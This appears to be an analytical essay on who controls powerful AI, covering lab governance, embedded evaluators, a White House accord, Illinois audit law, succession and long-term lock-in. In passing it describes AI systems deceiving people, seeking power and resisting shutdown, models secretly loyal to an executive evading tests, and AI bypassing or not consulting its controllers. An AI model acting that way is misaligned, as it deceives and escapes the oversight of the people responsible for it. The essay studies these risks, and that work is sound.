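| Anthropic's trust | The company's charter | Replace most of the directors, who can then dismiss them |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Contracts | Publish criticism |
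| White House accord | None | Embarrass a company that breaks its promise |
| Illinois audit law | None yet; takes effect in stages from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Make the company submit to audits and publish a summary |

None of them limits what a president may do with AI.

Anthropic has the most elaborate board arrangement, which it described to investors in a filing on 26 October 2026. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to appoint directors willing to dismiss him.

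Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters through a single special share, so public investors cannot outvote them. This protects the present controllers well against a hostile takeover, but it protects everyone else less because the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Something close to this happened at OpenAI in 2023, when the staff and an investor defeated the board, but Anthropic's charter seems to provide for such an override.

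KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* also reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members from outside the founding group, and that the company uses an exemption in the stock exchange's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. These arrangements are lawful, and they bind the chief executive as long as the directors want to use their powers and the staff would accept the result.

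### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that laboratories let outside evaluators work inside them, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

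Anthropic compares this to banking, where supervisors place permanent examiners in the largest banks. The comparison slightly overstates METR's power, because a bank cannot end its examiners' visit and the state can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only describe what it sees. METR is also not allowed to see customers' data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are built. Excluding legal material could matter in a power struggle, since a chief executive planning something improper might well ask the company's lawyers about it.

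Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture, which it pays directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had opposed such commercial ties in an open letter. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed people who said that, as of 5 October, both laboratories were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval over whole reports.

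OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, has six people working inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise, because the evaluators get the materials each study needs instead of an employee's general access. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

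That condition would be a serious weakness if an employee told Apollo that an executive was misusing a model. Employees may also be nervous about talking. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

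Apollo's study examines whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice. This is important for misalignment, but a model secretly loyal to the chief executive could pass such a test, because it would be doing what one of its developers intended. To detect this loyalty, evaluators would have to ask which developers knew about the intention. Four months is also short compared with the years over which a company's leaders might be tempted.

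### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive their reports. The heads of Microsoft, AMD and other technology companies attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

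Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no standard method of testing, so each company can choose its own auditor and largely decide how it is tested. Trump also announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the beginning of February 2027.

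Officials met the signatories again on 3 December and agreed on some dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists. The companies are to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet. In early December none of these dates had passed, so the accord was mostly promises.

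The accord's wording also fails to cover presidents or executives who keep control of AI models and abuse it, because it is about companies losing control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A hack that a chief executive intended would not break this promise. The accord's board committees could still be useful, because a committee that already receives independent reports is better placed to notice an executive's misconduct.

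### State audit laws

Illinois has gone further than the accord by passing a law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in stages from 1 January 2027 and applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. From January 2028, these companies must hire independent auditors every year to check whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. California and New York have similar laws but do not require audits, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

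Several of the duties would help against a power grab. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, a company must describe how it manages the risks of using its models internally and how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by "internal or external parties". This comes close to Forethought's demand for security that binds executives, although a chief executive could claim to be the one who authorises changes. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* adds that from 2028 companies must offer staff an anonymous way to report problems and may not punish them for using it.

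The Act's definition of a catastrophe is much less suitable. Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* says it requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or committed an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A bloodless seizure of power would not count, and a violent one probably wouldn't either if the plotters supervised the model carefully, because their supervision is a form of human oversight.

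An audit requirement that starts in January 2028 would also come too late to stop the chief executive in the AI Futures Project's story, who corrupts his company's models in August 2027. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that states were passing such laws despite Trump's warning not to. Congress could override these laws before the requirement takes effect or turn them into a national standard, though Mondaq considers federal legislation unlikely in the near term.

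Elections, budgets, impeachment and the courts therefore limit a president's use of AI just as they limit the rest of a president's conduct. These limits are stronger than anything in the accord. Lin's ruling for Anthropic showed that a court can still stop a president's officials from punishing an AI company. But legislators and judges would first have to find out what a president was doing with AI, and no arrangement described here requires the government to tell them.

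### When a controller dies, is dismissed or loses an election

Power changes hands most safely when it belongs to an office rather than a person. If a superintelligence obeys "the president", the American vice president takes over as soon as the president dies, and the system needs only reliable proof of the death. If it obeys a particular person, nobody has a right to command it after that person dies. An aide with the dead leader's credentials might hide the death and go on giving orders, or the system might keep following the leader's last wishes.

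If a ruler who has seized power names no heir, every senior colleague has a reason to prepare for a fight over the succession. Naming an heir could prevent this, but the heir would then gain from the ruler's early death. An elected president has less to fear from a vice president. Neither can keep the office for ever, and killing for a few years of power is rarely worth the risk, though a superintelligence could make that power much more valuable.

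Anthropic has planned for the departure of its founders. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each remaining founder has one vote on how to use their special share. If a simple majority decides, any four of the seven founders can control the share now, and any three could after two had left, so departures would at first concentrate the founders' power. Once most founders have left and the share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. No single election could then replace the whole board, which would slow both a hostile takeover and the removal of a bad board.

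Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. He thinks it looks suited to good corporate governance, with little special expertise in AI safety. This may be adequate for choosing a competent successor, but less so for judging that successor's claims about a superintelligence.

A dismissed chief executive can keep some control over the AI models. The board has to cancel the executive's access at the moment of dismissal, which requires engineers who answer to the board and have practised doing it. Any secret loyalty built into the models would still remain, and the new chief executive would be giving orders to models that served the old one. A change of leader is therefore a good time for a full audit, preferably by people whom neither leader chose.

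Elections create a different problem, because the loser stays in office for a time. The next American presidential election is on 7 November 2028, and the winner takes office on 20 January 2029. For those 74 days, a defeated president would lawfully command the armed forces and whatever AI the government had, with little to lose, since they would soon leave office anyway. An AI laboratory's lead over its rivals may last no longer than that. Congress could reduce the danger by barring changes to government AI systems during the handover unless the winner's representatives approve them, and by letting those representatives read the records of how the outgoing president used the systems.

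Leaders also leave more willingly if they have something to look forward to. In the earlier model of shared control, someone who will soon have no share should try to seize power if the chance of success is above 50 per cent, assuming they would lose as much by failing as they would gain by succeeding. If a safe and comfortable retirement is worth a fifth of that gain, the threshold rises to 60 per cent. A promise not to prosecute former presidents would make retirement safer, but it would also excuse what they had done in office, and so weaken some of the accountability that makes handovers worth protecting.

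The whole arrangement for controlling a superintelligence might also need to be replaced eventually. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first project to build human-level AI might grow into a world government, it should belong to a coalition of democratic countries and run under explicitly temporary rules, with a fixed date for replacing them. This would stop a few officials from settling the world's constitution during an emergency. But the group in control would have to give up its position on schedule, and perhaps nobody else would be strong enough to make it do so.

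## Could a winner hold power for good?

A group that refused to give up control of a superintelligence would still face problems that have brought down other regimes, such as rulers dying and leaving successors who may want something else. Francisco Franco governed Spain for 36 years and chose Juan Carlos as his heir to continue the regime. Franco died in November 1975, and Spain held free elections in June 1977.

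Other rulers lose power while still alive. In December 1989 Romanians revolted against Nicolae Ceaușescu, the army changed sides, and a firing squad shot him three days later. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Economic decline makes both kinds of defeat more likely, because a poor government struggles to pay soldiers and buy weapons. Beliefs can also change. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

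Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI could remove all these causes. The result would be lock-in, where a ruler, institution or set of values becomes fixed for a very long time. They think AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human would be enough, even without superintelligence. The table applies their reasoning to each cause.

| What has ended regimes | How AI might prevent it | What this requires |
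|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | AI systems don't age, and copies can replace any that are lost | Rulers who trust AI to continue their work, or medicine that stops human ageing |
| Revolt | Loyal machines watch opponents and outnumber them | A very large advantage in strength |
| Defection | AI replaces the soldiers and officials who might change sides | AI that stays loyal |
| Economic decline | AI does the work that keeps the regime going | Enough energy and materials |
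| Foreign defeat | No foreign power is strong enough to attack | A world government or complete dominance |
| Changes of belief | AI keeps pursuing the original goals | Goals that still make sense in a changed world |

Ending death would not be enough on its own to keep a winner in power for good. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and his co-authors cite, suggests that the average dictator would last only four years longer without ageing. Caplan, however, considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Both could be right, because most dictators may lose power before old age, while the regimes that outlive their founders change under new leaders.

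### Keeping a goal unchanged

Written laws preserve a founder's wishes poorly, because a text doesn't record what its authors would have wanted in cases they never considered. An institution could instead store its goals in an AI that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with the founders. If scientists learned to reproduce a human brain in a computer, the institution could store the founders' own minds.

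Computers sometimes corrupt the data they store, but an institution that keeps several copies can compare them to correct errors. Suppose that each copy has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong in a year, and that once a year the institution resets every copy to match the majority. With three copies, the chance that at least two go wrong in the same year is about 0.03 per cent. With nine, the chance that at least five do is about one in 80 million.

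These figures hold only if the copies fail independently. A meteor that hit a data centre would destroy every copy in it, so the institution would spread its copies across the Earth and eventually to other planets. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

Even perfectly stored goals may drift, because an AI that governs has to learn about the world, and what it learns might change its goals. The concepts in those goals may also become unclear. For example, an AI told to preserve democracy might have to decide whether a digital copy of a citizen can vote.

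Finnveden and colleagues propose that the institution refer such questions to fresh copies of the original AI, which have had no time to drift. It would give each copy the facts and arguments in a different order and let them discuss the answer. If the order changed their conclusions, the institution would know the process was unreliable. It could also frequently reset ordinary working systems to a tested state, and have other AIs supervise any that needed long experience.

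A vote among many copies removes random errors, but if the same argument misleads every copy, they will all vote the same way. An institution that feared this could forbid its AIs from considering the argument. It could also ban philosophy, or stop technological change so that fewer new questions arise.

### Keeping everyone else out

An institution with complete military and economic dominance could build enough loyal AI systems to outnumber everyone else. It could then watch people closely enough to stop them from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle other parts of space.

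Finnveden and colleagues think new technology is unlikely to unseat a dominant institution, even though it has often helped new ideas win, as the printing press helped Protestantism. In their view, an invention would have to give a powerless group an implausibly large advantage. Natural disasters would not be much of a threat either. An asteroid or volcano could throw up enough dust to block sunlight for years, but a well-prepared AI civilisation could use other sources of energy.

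Rulers might want this stability even if they had no plans for the distant future. If AI made politics and invention 50 times faster, half a century of wars and changes of power could happen in one year. Rulers who only wanted to keep their position for life would therefore need a much more stable system than any today. Once they had set up constant checks on AI and central enforcement of agreements, making the system last far longer might take little extra effort.

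### How strong is the case for lock-in?

*AGI and Lock-in* examines what would be possible, not what is likely. It assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution and let it defend itself. A single winner would first have to reach a similar position without their agreement.

The argument also assumes that developers can solve an easier version of the alignment problem. The AI systems would need only human-level ability, and their goals would only have to roughly match the intended ones. A dominant institution would also have no rivals to keep up with, so it could use slow and expensive safety methods. Finnveden and colleagues think people could solve this version with enough time and investment, but developers in a race may not have enough of either before they deploy powerful AI.

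They are confident that an institution could preserve information and defend itself, but less sure that its AIs would stay faithful. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a regime that accepted total stagnation would give its AIs little new to learn. They think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years if it met no alien civilisation.

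A winner might still lose power because of aliens, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources, or physical events on the scale of the universe. It may also be that all institutions that think hard about ethics reach similar conclusions, in which case only those that refused to think about it could keep very different values.

These periods require very high reliability. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, a regime with a constant yearly risk of collapse would need to keep that risk below about one in 9.5 million. Nobody could verify such a figure in advance. But a regime need not start out that reliable, because it could use each period of stability to prepare for a longer one. If its yearly risk began at 1 per cent and halved every 50 years, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of never falling.

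In that example, the regime has a 39 per cent chance of falling in its first 50 years, which is more than half of the total risk. The winner's early decades therefore matter most, while colleagues, subjects and foreign governments might still be able to resist.

### The slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute doubts that there would be a human winner. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he argues that a superintelligence would absorb power instead of granting it, so the first country or company to build one would not control it for long, if at all. By control he means being able to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down.

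He argues that control is a contest between people and the system, and that the system would win because it is faster and better at strategy. Competition would also press developers to hand more decisions to the system and neglect safeguards. But he thinks people would lose control even if the system were perfectly aligned, because they could not keep up with its speed or the complexity and depth of its thinking.

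His example is a human chief executive whose company runs 50 times faster than the executive does. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten 40-hour working weeks. If the executive takes an hour to answer a question, the employee who asked it waits more than two days. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, the employees mean well, but they find ways around an executive who is almost never available, and gradually take over the company's decisions. Clark, who works at Anthropic, finds this quite persuasive.

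*Control Inversion* attributes the executive's weakness to limited information, the difference in speed, and diverging goals. The last does not apply to a system assumed to be aligned. Human employees bypass a slow boss partly because they have their own deadlines and careers. An AI that wanted only to follow instructions would have no such reason, and it would wait if the boss wanted to approve every major decision.

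The other two differences remain. Suppose the system makes a million decisions a day and its controller can review 100. The controller sees one in 10,000, and has to rely on the system to choose which decisions to show and to explain them. A loyal system would choose the ones the controller most needed to see, but the controller could not easily check that it had done so.

What happens after someone wins control depends on what the system is aligned to. A system aligned to the controller's instructions might work so fast that it did the equivalent of months of work on a badly worded order before the controller noticed. A system aligned to the controller's interests might decide that the controller was better off not being consulted, in which case the controller would get good results without really being in charge.

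Aguirre distinguishes alignment from control. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that employees who disagree with a chief executive may still do as they are told, which makes them controlled but not aligned. A superintelligence might also be aligned without anyone controlling it.

The example is therefore a better argument that humans would lose control than that lock-in would fail. A system could preserve its founders' goals for millions of years even if they no longer understood what it was doing. Aguirre also expects people to lose the ability to change the system's goals. If he is right, the founders might be unable to correct a mistake that everyone, including them, had come to regret.

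A ruler without rivals could also slow the system down, whereas a company in a race can't wait two days for every answer. The pressure to delegate is therefore strongest before anyone has won, and the leader may have handed over too much by the time it wins. Aguirre accepts that people might in theory control a superintelligence by using mathematical proofs to check its behaviour and expanding its abilities gradually, but he thinks developers would have to reverse almost everything they do now.

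He also cites experiments in which AI systems deceived people, sought power or resisted shutdown. These results are reasons to fear that a superintelligence would be misaligned, but they do not show that people would lose control of an aligned one.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, takes nearly the opposite view of the danger. He thinks the fundamental problem is the power that superintelligence will confer, whether or not the system gets out of control. If a person could hold that power, the outcome would depend heavily on their character.

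### Would a secure ruler become a better one?

Seth Herd argued in 2026 that rule by one person might turn out well. He fears what would happen if many people commanded self-improving AIs. He thinks most people wish others more good than harm, and that people in power are only modestly worse than average. In his view, the powerful have behaved badly mainly because they had to compete for power and could lose it. A monarch who lost the throne, for example, might be killed or tortured along with their family.

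Past rulers also depended on their subjects' work and on advisers who flattered them. Herd gives the example of a Soviet party chief in the Ryazan region who told Nikita Khrushchev that he could triple meat production. To meet the target, the region slaughtered so many animals that production later collapsed. A loyal superintelligence could have warned Khrushchev that the promise was absurd.

A ruler with a superintelligence and no rivals would fear nobody and need nobody's labour. The ruler could make everyone rich just by telling the AI to. Over decades or centuries, the ruler could hear criticism, ask the AI whether the critics were right, and become a better person. Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance of a truly horrible one at 1 to 10 per cent.

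He stresses that these are uncertain guesses and that few people have studied the question. No ruler has ever had such secure power, and the psychological evidence is indirect. He would prefer developers to wait, or to build AI with good values of its own.

In a written debate on whether powerful AI should obey one or a few people, Herd's opponent replied that subjects have usually fared worse under less accountable rulers. King Leopold II treated Belgians well, while people in the Congo suffered terribly under his rule. Since the same man ruled both, the opponent attributed the difference to how much power he had over each. Herd attributed the abuse to the profits from Congolese rubber, which a ruler with a superintelligence would not need. The comparison can't settle which explanation is right, because Leopold had both more power in the Congo and a stronger motive to exploit people there.

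The opponent also points to the treatment of Native Americans. The early United States did not need their labour, but this did not protect them, because the country wanted their land. Herd answers that a ruler with the resources of many planets could easily leave people enough to live well. But a ruler who could be generous to humans might prefer to create other beings and favour them. A ruler with strong religious or political beliefs might use the AI to remake everyone else.

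They also disagree about whether a ruler would get honest advice. Herd expects a superintelligence to be honest unless the ruler asks for flattery, and thinks the ruler would remember having asked. His opponent thinks rulers would never accept an AI that questioned them, and cites the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic remove its limits on Claude, but that dispute was about how the military could use the model, not whether its advice was honest. A general might want a machine that obeys every order and still reports bad news accurately. The opponent's worry about flattery is more convincing in the long run, because a ruler who hears less criticism may also see less reason to ask for it.

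One reader objected that comfort often makes people complacent, and that a ruler could do something irreversible before thinking seriously about ethics. Suppose that each day the ruler has a one in 1,000 chance of beginning that reflection, and a one in 4,000 chance of changing themselves or the AI in a way that rules it out for ever. The ruler will then reflect in 80 per cent of cases. If both chances are one in 1,000, this falls to 50 per cent. Ruling for centuries doesn't improve these odds, because it gives both events more time to happen.

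Herd replied that the ruler would not have to become wise, because anyone who cared even slightly more about helping people than hurting them could tell the AI to improve people's lives. This is his best argument, and it gives a reason to expect less deliberate cruelty than history might suggest. But it depends on the ruler already feeling secure. If rulers have to stabilize their regimes early to survive, they may choose permanent arrangements while they still feel the fear that Herd blames for past cruelty.

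### Could a kind ruler choose too little?

A ruler who wanted to help everyone might still settle for much less than was possible. Most people, for example, would probably accept an offer of ten billion years in which everyone on Earth lived better than anyone ever has, on condition that nobody ever used resources from outside the solar system.

Whether that would be a mistake depends on how much the number of good lives matters. Suppose humanity could otherwise have filled a billion planets with equally good lives. If twice as many good lives are twice as valuable, accepting the offer gives up all but a billionth of the possible value. If what matters is that the people who exist live well, accepting the offer may give up almost nothing. The writer who devised this example no longer endorses the essay it comes from, and a reader of that essay doubted that humanity would stay on Earth, since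 most visions of the future include settling space.

A kind ruler could make other large mistakes, such as never recognising that some AI systems could suffer. The methods that keep a regime stable would make this mistake worse, since they may involve creating, testing and resetting vast numbers of AI minds. Finnveden and colleagues leave open whether treating AI systems this way would be a moral catastrophe, but think developers might be able to build systems that the treatment would not harm.

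Committees and elected governments could also settle for too little. Their members might agree only on modest plans, or fix a constitution for the AI before asking it what other futures were possible. Some writers therefore recommend a "long reflection", a period in which people avoid irreversible choices while they work out what they want.

### Stable and good are different questions

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as a shift from great uncertainty about an important feature of the long-term future to a much smaller range of likely outcomes. Those outcomes can be good or bad. Human extinction would be an extreme example of lock-in. A guarantee of basic rights could also be locked in, and some lasting protection might be necessary to stop a later tyrant from locking in much worse values.

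An institution could also be stable in some respects and open to change in others. It might prevent anyone from seizing power or building a rival army, while allowing voters to change its laws and goals. It would work in much the same way as a dictatorship, since its AI systems would have to keep following the original rules and resist being corrupted, but those rules would protect voters' ability to change course rather than a dictator's wishes.

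Temporary stability can improve the final choice by giving a ruler time to reflect. Suppose a ruler's present plan has a 70 per cent chance of being good, and ten years of reflection would raise this to 90 per cent. If the ruler has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing power to someone who would impose a terrible plan, waiting gives about an 81 per cent chance of a good outcome. If the yearly risk is 5 per cent, waiting gives only about 54 per cent, so the ruler would do better to act now or reduce the risk first.
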